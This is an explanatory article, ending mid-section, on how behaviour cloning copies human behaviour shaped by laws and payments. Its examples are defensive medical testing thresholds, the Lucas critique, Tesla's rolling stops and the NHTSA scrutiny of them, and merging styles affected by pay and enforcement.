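# Imitation learning from people whose behaviour was shaped by local laws and payments

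## How a model comes to copy behaviour shaped by incentives

Imitation learning trains a computer model on records of what people did, so that it acts as they did in similar situations. These people are called demonstrators. In driving, they are motorists whose cars carried cameras and sensors, and in medicine, they are doctors whose orders, prescriptions and notes are in hospital records. Language models also learn by imitation in their first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Much of that text records how its writers did their jobs.

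Demonstrators work under an incentive regime, which consists of the laws, enforcement, liability and payment rules that reward or punish them in one place and time. A driver knows roughly how often the police watch a given junction. A doctor knows that a missed diagnosis can end in court, or that an insurer pays for a scan but not for a long conversation. Some of what demonstrators do is a response to these incentives and has little to do with the task itself. A model that copies demonstrators can copy that part too, and its owners may then use it in a country or decade with different rules.

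### What the training objective contains

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the whole matter as ordinary prediction. The training data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that a demonstrator took in it. The model, which the field calls a policy and writes π, gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following sum as large as possible:

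Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

In words, the model should give the highest probability it can to the actions the demonstrators took. The robotics paper *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) derives this sum from the broader aim of finding the policy whose behaviour differs least from the expert's. If one measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, then minimising it over the recorded situations is equivalent to maximising the sum. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) traces the method's use in cars back to Pomerleau's work on lane following. It attributes the method's appeal to scale, because a carmaker can collect driving from a large fleet and nobody has to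 write a rule for each thing that may happen on a road.

The formula includes the situation, the action and the action's probability, but not the reason for the action. Suppose that 100 records show the same kind of patient and that the doctor ordered a scan in 90 of them. If the model gives probability q to ordering the scan, the sum is 90 log q + 10 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.9. The result is the same if 50 of those 90 doctors ordered the scan because they thought the patient needed it, 30 because they feared a lawsuit, and 10 because their hospital earned money on it. More records of the same kind would make the estimate of q more precise, but they would not show how many scans were ordered for each reason.

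Fitting a model by behaviour cloning requires no assumption about the quality of the demonstrations, and works as well on bad driving as on good. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that spans economics and machine learning, write that one can learn a decision rule from state-action pairs without assuming that the expert acts optimally. However, deploying the model because the demonstrators were good at their work requires assuming that they were good at the specific thing the new user wants done. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) is right about this step when it states that behaviour cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, points out that the objectives of the task enter behaviour cloning only implicitly,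 through the demonstrated behaviour. Any other objectives the demonstrators had enter the same way.

### One testing rule, five possible reasons

Incentive-shaped behaviour is behaviour that demonstrators would change or drop if the task stayed the same but the incentives were different. A small example from medicine shows how a clone picks it up.

A doctor must decide whether to test a patient for a disease. Let p be the chance that the patient has it, B the patient's benefit if the test finds it, and c the cost and harm of the test. Let L be the value to the doctor of the legal protection that the test brings. Both B and L count only if the disease is there, since a patient can hardly sue over a missed disease when there was none to miss. A doctor who weighs all of this orders the test when

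p(B + L) ≥ c.

If B = 100, L = 150 and c = 5, in any common unit, the doctor tests every patient whose chance of disease is at least 5/250, or 2%. Where doctors face no lawsuits, L is zero and the threshold rises to 5/100, or 5%. The disease, the test and the patients are the same in both places, but patients whose chance lies between 2% and 5% get the test only where doctors face lawsuits. Their tests are incentive-shaped by the definition above.

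Engineers train a clone on records from the first regime and install it in a hospital where L is zero. The clone has learned to recommend a test when a patient's chance of having the condition is at least 2%. It contains no separate quantity L that anyone could set to zero, so it still recommends tests for patients between 2% and 5%. For 1,000 patients with a 3% chance each, the tests find 30 cases, worth 3,000 to the patients, at a cost of 5,000, for a net loss of 2,000. Under the old regime, the same tests also gave doctors legal protection worth 4,500, but they provide no such benefit in the new hospital.

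The numbers are only illustrative, but the decision model behind them comes from published work. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses two thresholds where the example has one. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. DeKay and Asch (1998), in *Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?*, added the doctor's own liability to that framework to work out how defensive testing affects patients' interests. How much lawsuits change doctors' testing in practice is an empirical question that belongs with the evidence on defensive medicine.

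The difficulty for anyone who looks at the clone, or at the records, is that a 2% threshold can come about in several ways.

| Why the doctor tests from 2% | Values that give the threshold | If lawsuits disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a lawsuit | B = 100, L = 150, c = 5 | Threshold rises to 5% |
| A fee of 3 to the doctor for each test | B = 100, L = 0, c = 5, less the fee | No change |
| A taste for thoroughness | The doctor values detection at 250; L = 0, c = 5 | No change |
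| A cheaper or safer test | B = 100, L = 0, c = 2 | No change |
| An error about risk | B = 100, L = 0, c = 5; the doctor takes each chance to be 2.5 times what it is | No change |

If the records show only the patients and the orders, these five doctors leave identical records, and training on any of them yields the same clone. The fee makes the doctor's behaviour incentive-shaped just as the lawsuits do, though it takes a change in payment to reveal it. The thorough doctor would carry on under any law. The doctor with the cheaper test has adapted sensibly to local conditions, as a driver does who brakes early on ice: there the task itself is different. (A clone of that doctor would still go wrong in a hospital where the test costs 5. Behaviour that travels badly need not have come from an incentive.)

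Error is harder to separate from the effect of incentives, because it also makes the record a poor guide to what the expert knows. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and software that predicts what a radiologist will say copies those errors along with the expert judgement it was meant to learn. The same argument applies to a radiologist who hedges a report for fear of a lawsuit, but the remedies for error do not work in that case. Tired radiologists make mistakes on different films, so averaging several readings removes much of the error, and a developer can also look for better readers. Fear of lawsuits pushes all the doctors under one legal regime in the same direction, so averaging does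 not remove its effect. Finding better doctors does not help either, because a doctor who estimates p more accurately will apply the 2% rule more accurately.

Real records probably hold both kinds of distortion. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) named both in the title of *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (moral hazard is the economists' term for what people do when somebody else bears the cost). They warned that machine learning in health care can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Their later paper, *Diagnosing Physician Error*, gives some idea of how one might tell the two distortions apart. It compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with each patient's predicted risk. Doctors tested predictably low-risk patients, who did not benefit, and left predictably high-risk patients untested. Fear of lawsuits could explain the extra tests, but it does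 not easily explain the missing ones, because a positive L in the formula can only lower the threshold.

Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. A doctor who trained under seniors who dreaded lawsuits may keep to the 2% rule for decades after a reform, and may sincerely regard it as good medicine. By then, a habit that began as self-protection has become a preference, and whether the doctor "would change" under other rules depends on how long one waits. It seems best to ask the question of a whole profession that has had time to settle into the new rules, though that still doesn't give a sharp boundary.

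An alternative to copying the rule is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve) from the observed behaviour and then works out what to do from the reward. Applied to the doctor, it would recover B, L and c, and the engineer could then remove L to get the 5% rule for the new hospital. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, say a principal justification for such methods is that one can ask what people would do if the decision problem changed and their preferences did not. The approach works at scale. Rawat and Rust cite a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as in the case of the five doctors, and a reward of zero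 for everything makes any behaviour look optimal. Records from one regime do not contain the information needed to tell B from L, a problem for the later discussion of detection.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem half a century ago. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning to "structural" econometrics, which estimates people's preferences, and imitation learning to "reduced-form" econometrics, which summarises their behaviour. They cite Robert Lucas for the view that structural models better predict the effects of new policies.

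In the 1970s, government advisers relied on large statistical models of the economy. These had equations for consumption, investment and wages, with coefficients estimated from past data. To judge a proposed policy, advisers entered the new tax rate or budget and kept the coefficients fixed. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the coefficients reflect decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. If the policy changes and people understand the change, their best decisions change, and so do the coefficients. In his notation, the behavioural parameters θ are a function θ(λ) of the policy parameters λ.

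Lucas's example of the investment tax credit shows how large the effect can be. The credit lowers the price of new equipment, and the standard estimates assumed that firms took each change in it to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas compared different rules for the credit while keeping the firms and their technology the same, with a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year. He calculated that switching on a frequent but short-lived credit would raise the capital stock that firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. The ratio was about 4.5 for a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one.

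Lucas thought his objection to the models was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, but he added that success in such forecasts does not show that a model can predict the effects of a change of policy. The same caution applies to clones. Developers commonly test a clone on records held back from training, which come from the same doctors under the same regime, so the clone with the 2% threshold gets a perfect score. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique for learned models in general: a model that fits people's behaviour and the policy rule together is biased outside its training regime, while a model that keeps preferences separate from the rule allows its user to swap in a new rule.

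The parallel with Lucas is limited. He was writing about forecasts of people, which failed because people re-optimised when the rules changed while the coefficients stayed fixed. His argument would apply directly if a hospital used a clone to predict what local doctors will order, because the clone would predict tests between 2% and 5% that those doctors never order. But a clone that makes the decisions itself is not forecasting anyone's behaviour, and it does not re-optimise when the rules change. The harm in the example arises because the demonstrators' decision rules vary with the regime, as Lucas assumed, while the clone's stay the same.

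A clone can take the regime into account. Rawat and Rust note that reduced-form models can predict the effects of some policy changes if past policy varied enough to serve as an input. Likewise, a clone can learn a 2% threshold for one regime and a 5% threshold for the other if its training records come from both and include something that marks the regime, such as the state or the date. It would have no basis for predicting behaviour under a third regime unlike either. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its data contain little variation from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. A clone trained on demonstrators from a single jurisdiction has much the same problem.

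Lucas showed that a rule of behaviour can shift when policy does, but economists still dispute how much this matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch's 2005 finding of "a modest empirical importance" for Lucas's critique in models of monetary policy with Lindé's 2001 argument that the usual test cannot detect the problem in small samples. The size of the effect is also uncertain for L. If lawsuits have little influence on how doctors practise, their clone will carry little lawsuit-driven behaviour to other countries.

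### Four questions to put to each case

Whoever asserts that a model has some trait because of an incentive makes several claims at once, and any of them can fail while the rest hold. They come down to four questions:

1. Did the incentive change what people did?
2. Did that behaviour enter the training data?
3. Does the model show the trait because of the data?
4. Does the trait persist where the incentive is absent?

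The best evidence on whether an incentive changed behaviour comes from natural experiments, in which researchers study how people respond to a change or difference in rules that the researchers did not make. For example, one state might limit what patients can win in court while its neighbour does not. Even a clear result doesn't show whether a model's training data contains the behaviour. A habit that is common in a profession may be rare in that data if developers discarded recordings they disliked, bought their data from one unusual hospital, or used no human demonstrators.

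The hardest step is usually establishing that the model got the trait from the data, because models also acquire traits in other ways. A designer may have chosen the trait, as when an engineer sets by hand how far a car may exceed the speed limit. The trait may also result from a perception error. A car whose cameras miss a stop sign will drive past it even if the drivers it learned from always stopped. Later training is another possible source. After a language model has learned to copy human text, developers add safety training that makes it more cautious, so a chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor may not have learned this from doctors.

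A model can even learn a trait from demonstrations when no demonstrator had it. Codevilla and colleagues trained driving models in a simulator on recordings of a software driver that always obeyed the rules of the road and was not subject to wages or fines. The trained models nevertheless stopped too much and had trouble starting again. The researchers traced this to the data. A car standing at a red light is nearly always still standing a moment later, so the models came to associate low speed with not accelerating, whatever the light showed. The researchers called this the inertia problem. To counter it, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which made it less dependent on the speed reading. Someone who saw only the trained car hesitating at a green light might well have wrongly attributed the hesitation to nervous human drivers and strict policing.

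Observation can show whether a trait persists without the incentive, but only in cases where the trait would change the decision. In the testing example, the clone and the local doctors agree about every patient below 2% and every patient at 5% or above. A trial with few patients between those figures would show almost no difference between them, even though the clone still used its old threshold.

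## Rolling stops: learning from drivers who rarely stop fully

A driver makes a rolling stop by slowing down at a stop sign, looking, and driving on without fully stopping. American traffic law requires a full stop, and most drivers know it. Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs for two unrelated reasons. Between 2020 and 2022, engineers had programmed them to do it. In 2023, a new version did it after it had learned to drive from video of people driving. An observer could hardly have told the two apart, but only the new version's rolling stops can be imitation.

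### The function that engineers wrote

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's name for software that steers, brakes and accelerates while an attentive driver supervises and stays responsible for obeying the law. In October 2020 Tesla sent a test version, FSD Beta, to a limited group of owners, with a function named "rolling stop". Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, gives seven conditions for it:

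1. The owner had enabled the function in the FSD Beta settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

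If all seven conditions held, the car went through at up to 5.6 mph. Otherwise it stopped completely. The limit is 2.5 metres per second, a round number, which suggests that somebody wrote it into the code. A model trained on human driving would be unlikely to produce such an exact cut-off, or a switch in the settings menu.

Tesla's staff met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, and the company decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla disabled the function with an over-the-air software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, a notice to owners in the United States and Canada, adds that later releases would also omit it.

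Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that there had been no safety issue, because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and no cars or pedestrians were present. NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) states the regulator's position that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from the function, which gives Musk some support, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how many junctions the cars rolled through. His argument also relies on the car's detection. The fourth and fifth conditions are met whenever the software detects nobody, even if it has missed a cyclist, and a full stop gives the software and the supervising driver more time to notice the mistake.

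### Version 12 and the 0.5% figure

In August 2023 Musk streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S running version 12 of FSD, which was not yet public. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reported Musk as saying that version 11 used over 300,000 lines of C++ code to control the car, with explicit instructions for things such as roundabouts. He said that version 12 had almost none of this code, with no line for stopping at stop signs, and that it had learned to mimic human drivers from video recorded by Tesla customers' cars.

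At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted stop marking without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, sitting beside Musk, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted on it.

The 0.5% figure may be unreliable, because it comes from a remark during a livestream and Kothari's account gives no sample size, list of places or definition of a stop. The definition matters because a car's speed data can register a crawl at half a mile an hour that a police officer would accept as a stop. Tesla owners may also differ from other drivers. Still, even if the true figure were 100 times higher, full stops would make up only half of the data.

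### Why a clone would roll, and what it takes to stop it

A clone matches the frequencies in its data, as with the doctors' scans. If 5 of every 1,000 clips of cars at stop signs show a full stop, the clone assigns a probability of 0.005 to stopping fully.

The car's behaviour then depends on how the software turns probabilities into driving. If it draws an action at random according to the probabilities, the car stops fully at one sign in 200. If it always takes the most probable action, the car never stops fully. Some models produce a single speed instead of probabilities. Engineers commonly train these to minimise squared error, which makes the average speed the best answer. If the rolling drivers slow to 4 mph, the average is 0.995 × 4 + 0.005 × 0 = 3.98 mph, so the car rolls through every sign at almost the same speed as those drivers.

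One remedy is to make the rare clips count for more. If each full-stop clip counts w times as much as a rolling one, full stops make up a share of 0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995) of the weighted data. Setting that share to 95% gives

w = (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.995 / 0.005) = 19 × 199 = 3,781.

Each clip of a full stop would have to count about 3,800 times as much as a clip of a roll. This is an illustration and not Tesla's published method. The answer also depends heavily on the figure that Elluswamy gave:

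| Full stops in the data | Weight for 95% full stops | Weight for 99% full stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,781 | 19,701 |
| 5% | 361 | 1,881 |
| 20% | 76 | 396 |

Weights this large make the model depend on very few clips. In a set of 100,000 clips, 500 would show full stops, and after reweighting those 500 would supply 95% of what the model learns about stop signs. The effective size of the whole set would be about 554 clips, by a standard formula for weighted samples (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights). Discarding data has much the same effect, since a developer who kept all 500 full stops could keep only 26 of the 99,500 rolls to reach the same 95% share. Any peculiarity of the few hundred drivers who stopped, such as waiting too long afterwards, would then become the car's normal behaviour.

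Drivers also stop for particular reasons, such as an approaching lorry or a police car they have seen. Suppose that a fifth of the clips show busy junctions, where 2% of drivers stop fully, and the rest show empty ones, where 0.1% do. The overall share is still about 0.5%. With a weight of 3,781, the model learns to stop fully at about 99% of busy junctions but only 79% of empty ones, and its overall rate is 83%, well short of the target. If nobody in the data ever stopped at an empty junction, no weight would help there, because there would be no examples to multiply. The developer would need new demonstrations or another way to remove such traits.

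### Weak enforcement or convenience?

A rough calculation suggests that rolling through stop signs depends on policing as well as convenience. Suppose a full stop takes 2.5 seconds longer than a roll, the driver values time at $20 an hour, and a ticket costs $200. The stop then costs the driver about 1.4 cents, and rolling is worthwhile as long as the chance of a ticket is below about 1 in 14,400. A driver who meets four stop signs a day passes about that many in ten years, so such a driver does better to roll if they expect less than one ticket a decade.

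On these invented but plausible numbers, drivers roll through stops for convenience, and weak enforcement lets them. Rolling is therefore incentive-shaped if stricter policing would make drivers stop, however little they think about the police now, but not if the habit is so settled that tickets would make no difference.

The best evidence that policing changes driving comes mainly from highways outside cities, where stop signs matter much less than speed. In February 2003 budget cuts led the Oregon State Police to lay off about 35% of its road troopers. *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (Gregory DeAngelo and Benjamin Hansen, 2014) found that citations then dropped sharply and road injuries and deaths rose. This is a good natural experiment because the layoffs didn't result from any change in how people drove, and it shows that drivers respond to the number of police. A closer test for rolling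 stops would compare junctions where a town had installed stop-sign cameras with similar junctions where it had not.

Elluswamy's figure is a single number for all drivers, so it can't settle the matter. If it is roughly right, very few of the drivers in Tesla's data can have faced enforcement strict enough to make them stop. The data would then give a clone almost no examples of how people behave under strict enforcement, much as Danish data contain almost no examples of cheap new cars in the case Rawat and Rust describe.

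### The federal investigation of FSD's traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. The document does not describe rolling stops, although it allows the agency to consider other kinds of violation.

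These incidents should not be counted as further examples of copied habits. Matching frequencies reproduces common offences, and few drivers turn into oncoming traffic. In some of the red-light cases the car stopped completely and then drove off against the light, which human drivers seldom do. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem. A fault tied to a single junction looks more like a local failure of perception or mapping than a habit learned from drivers in general.

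A car's failure to stop at a stop sign does not by itself show that it learned to make rolling stops. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, failed to stop at a stop sign and struck a Honda Civic, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was active. The headline calls the system "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", so it may have been Autopilot, a separate and simpler Tesla product. Even if it was Full Self-Driving, the software may not have detected the sign, whereas a rolling stop requires a car to respond to the sign by slowing down.

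The investigation could in time provide some of the evidence that outsiders lack. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, the agency reported 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and 4 media reports, and defined the alleged defect to include wrong responses to signs as well as to signals and lane markings. For each crash, it asked Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and sets out how the software classified the signals and signs, whether it was right, and what it planned to do. Such a record would separate a car that misread a sign from one that read it correctly and went ahead anyway. (It would not show where the decision to go ahead came from. For that, one would need the training data.)

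Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company asked for more time partly because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. On 20 March, NHTSA granted a further extension, which moved the deadline for the last of the crash data to 17 April. According to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation, on 2 September 2026, and the agency had not ordered a recall.

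### The four questions

The incentive probably changed what people did. The Oregon layoffs show that drivers respond to policing, and rolling through a stop sign gains a driver so little that a modest risk of a ticket should outweigh it. But this is an inference from highway evidence and arithmetic, and it doesn't show how many drivers would stop fully under strict enforcement.

That behaviour almost certainly entered the training data if version 12 learned from customers' driving, as Musk said, but it is less clear how much of it did. Musk also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, which implies that Tesla selects its clips. Elluswamy's 0.5% may therefore describe what the company recorded rather than what it used for training.

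Engineers wrote the rolling-stop function recalled in 2022, perhaps with human custom in mind, so the car did not learn it from recordings. Version 12 probably did learn to roll through stops from its training data. The roll in Palo Alto is weak evidence on its own, because a car that detected the sign late could also roll, as could one that stops fully 95% of the time. Musk's remark about training is better evidence. If Tesla had to train the car specially to stop, then presumably it did not stop fully when it learned from ordinary driving alone. But Musk was an executive speaking at a product demonstration, and he had some interest in presenting full stops as the regulators' idea. A published comparison of the model before and after the special training would be much stronger evidence.

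*Does the trait persist where the incentive is absent?* In this case the incentive changed within one country. A person who rolls through an empty junction risks an occasional ticket, but a manufacturer whose software does the same has to answer to a regulator and may have to recall every car that runs it. Tesla therefore faced much stricter enforcement than the drivers in the videos, on the same streets and under the same traffic law. The car in Palo Alto still rolled through a stop, apparently after Tesla had trained it not to. That was a single stop by an unreleased version, and it doesn't show what a later version would do in a country where drivers usually stop. FSD's speed settings and its approval in Europe make that kind of question easier to examine.

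## Aggressive merging: driving styles shaped by pay, enforcement and other drivers

A driver joining a busy road must choose a gap between two cars. Traffic law usually requires only that the merge be safe, so drivers decide for themselves how large a gap they need. Those who gain more by hurrying, or who seldom see the police, may accept smaller gaps. A model trained on recordings of their driving can learn to do the same. This trait is harder to trace to an incentive than rolling stops were, because a driver who takes small gaps may be doing what everyone nearby expects.

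### Bus drivers paid by the passenger

Buses in Santiago, Chile, provide good evidence that pay changes driving style. Before 2007 most of the city's bus drivers kept 10–20% of each fare, which was about 50 US cents, while two companies paid their drivers a fixed wage. Drivers paid by the fare could reach waiting passengers first by overtaking the bus in front. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2005) compared the two groups on similar routes, using accident figures from the Chilean police and records of the intervals between buses. Some of the intervals came from *sapos* ("frogs"), freelancers who stood at bus stops and told drivers, for a fee, how long ago the previous bus had passed.

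Buses with drivers paid per passenger had 10.03 accidents per million kilometres, about 67% more than the 5.98 for buses with fixed-wage drivers. For accidents the bus drivers caused, the rates were 5.02 and 2.88, a difference of 74%. In a survey, 63% of per-passenger drivers said they "always" tried to pass the bus in front when two were travelling together. The evidence on speed is more descriptive. A passage from the study, quoted in the blog post *Report Report Report 1*, describes drivers who accelerated hard away from stops, "often in complete disregard for the stability or comfort of the passenger".

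Per-passenger pay also shortened passengers' waits, since drivers who watched the distance to the next bus bunched together less. The 2005 paper reported average waits roughly 10% longer on fixed-wage routes, and the journal version, Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2015), reported waits 13% shorter under per-passenger pay.

The fixed-wage accident rate is based on only 39 accidents that fixed-wage buses caused between January and July 2004, against 1,941 for the much larger per-passenger fleet. If accidents are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the fixed-wage rate runs from about 2.1 to 3.9 per million kilometres, still well below the per-passenger rate of 5.02. A more serious problem is that drivers were not assigned to the two schemes at random. According to *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*, the two fixed-wage companies held recently awarded concessions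 for routes feeding metro stations. Those routes may have had easier traffic, and the companies may have hired more careful drivers. Given the drivers' own account of overtaking, pay probably explains part of the 67% difference, but perhaps not all of it.

### Ride-hailing fleets as a source of training data

Some drivers who are paid by the trip may now be supplying data to developers of self-driving cars. In January, *Uber launches AV Labs to collect long-tail autonomous vehicle data* (Awan, 2026) reported that Uber had set up a team to collect recordings of rare traffic situations. According to CBS News' *Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars*, Uber would begin with its 50,000 fleet partners, which are people or companies that own several vehicles and manage the drivers. These partners would fit sensor kits to their cars. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* states that the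 footage helps train AI systems to recognise and respond to complex traffic, and that Uber shares it with developers. Uber also planned to put 500 sensor-equipped cars on the road in 2026 for partners including Avride, Waymo and WeRide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*.

Drivers paid by the trip gain from finishing each one sooner. This incentive is probably weaker than it was in Santiago, because an app assigns the passengers and drivers don't gain a fare by overtaking another Uber. The drivers of the 500 special cars may not be paid by the trip.

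It is also unclear how far developers copy these drivers. Uber's cameras face outwards, and a developer can use the footage only to teach a car to recognise pedestrians. But a developer could also use the location and time recorded with the footage to work out how the driver steered and braked. Telematics Wire reports that Uber also plans to run its partners' software in "shadow mode", where the software makes decisions without controlling the car and engineers compare those decisions with what the human did. If the engineers treat each disagreement as the software's mistake, they make the human's driving style the standard.

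Zachary Greenberger, who runs the driving-data company Nexar, told CBS News that fleet drivers are professionals and less likely than inexperienced drivers to get into "crazy situations". He was questioning the value of Uber's data. We can't infer much from this about how fleet drivers merge, since a skilled driver in a hurry can merge into small gaps all day without incident.

### Different countries, or just different roads?

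Comparing driving styles between countries requires recordings of similar junctions. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) includes drone recordings from the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, all of which drive on the right. Two of the recorded sites are "zipper" merges, where two lanes become one and cars are supposed to take turns. The German recording has 574 vehicles in 38 minutes (about 15 a minute), and the Chinese one has 10,359 in 95 minutes (about 109 a minute).

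Those figures show why comparing the two countries directly would mislead. The Chinese site is a highway entrance, and its count includes cars in neighbouring lanes, while the German site is an urban road. Drivers in dense traffic have mostly small gaps available, so they take smaller ones whatever their temperament. The dataset also has three roundabouts with similar rules, in the United States, Germany and China. The Chinese roundabout is the quietest, at about 9 vehicles a minute against 24 and 20 at the others. Zhan and colleagues write of "remarkable distinctions" in driving culture, which is plausible, but measuring them would require comparing drivers who were offered the same gap at the same speed.

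Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *COTTA*, took a model trained on American data to predict the paths of other vehicles and tested it on recordings from Daejeon and Sejong in South Korea. The model predicts several possible paths for each vehicle, and its error is the average distance between the closest of them and the path the vehicle took. The error was 0.767 before tuning and 0.182 after the researchers tuned part of the model on Korean data. A model trained only on Korean data had an error of 0.540, so the American training was useful in Korea once the model had been tuned.

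The tuning could have corrected for many differences besides driving style. Korean roads have different layouts, and the Korean recordings included two seconds of past movement instead of the five in the American ones. Two vehicles collected all the Korean data on predefined routes, so the tuned model may also have learned those particular streets.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a clone trained on 3,200 recorded scenarios from Boston in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The clone reached its destination in 42% of trials. It failed after leaving the road in 36% and after a collision in only 3.9%, with a few trials involving both. Most of the other failures were from running out of time. A clone trained on the same amount of Singapore driving did only moderately better, at 55%. When the researchers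 let the Boston clone practise on Singapore's map, with no recordings of Singapore drivers, its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. Most of the Boston clone's original failures therefore can't have come from a lack of local driving style. But the success rate could miss differences in style, such as a car that arrives safely but merges the way Boston drivers do, and the paper says that maps alone do not capture local driving culture well.

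Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, a planning model trained only on Boston recordings. In Boston, 0.01% of its planned paths would have led to a collision, compared with 0.10% in Singapore's Queenstown district and 0.51% in Holland Village, another Singapore district. Traffic law and fines are the same in both districts, so they cannot explain the fivefold difference.

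Driving models can also do worse in a new city because they have memorised the places they trained on. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard driving benchmark lie within four metres of a training scene. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two models, both lost about 11 points on a 100-point driving score in Pittsburgh, but less than one point in the other cities. A model with no cameras or other sensors, which could not recognise a place, lost 3.3 points. Pittsburgh drivers work under much the same incentives as Boston drivers, so a loss of this size can occur without a great change of law or culture. A study that attributes a drop in performance abroad to foreign driving habits needs to subtract this effect first.

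### An experiment on the expert's style

Changing the driving style in the data while keeping everything else the same is a cleaner test of whether style affects a model. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, using the driving simulator CARLA. Their demonstrator was a rule-based program with access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. By default, it slowed early for a pedestrian who was about to step into the road, even if a parked car still hid the pedestrian from view. The researchers adjusted its settings so that it braked later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then visible.

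Models trained on the adjusted program hit pedestrians about a quarter as often as models trained on the original, although the program's own rate of hitting pedestrians did not change. This is probably because the trained models received only sensor data. The original program often braked for no reason visible in that data, so a model could not easily learn when to brake. The adjusted program braked when a person stood in front of the car.

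The change in style made no difference to the demonstrator's safety but a large difference to its imitators' safety. The demonstrator that looked more cautious produced the more dangerous models, the opposite of what we would expect if a clone simply inherited its teacher's caution. Human drivers also react to things a camera may not pick up, such as a glance from the driver behind, so recordings of polite merging could fail to teach politeness for the same reason. This is a guess, because the experiment concerned braking and involved no human drivers or pay schemes.

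### How an incentive can become a convention

Merging is harder to judge than stopping because the right choice depends on other drivers. A full stop at a stop sign is lawful and reasonably safe almost anywhere, but whether a two-second gap is large enough to merge into depends partly on whether the driver behind it expects someone to take it.

A driver who accepts shorter gaps has more chances to merge. In a simple model of traffic, the gaps between cars follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so short gaps are common and long ones rare. The share of gaps longer than t seconds is then e^(−t/m). If the mean is 1.5 seconds, a car that needs 3 seconds can use e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the gaps, while a car that needs 2 seconds can use 26%.

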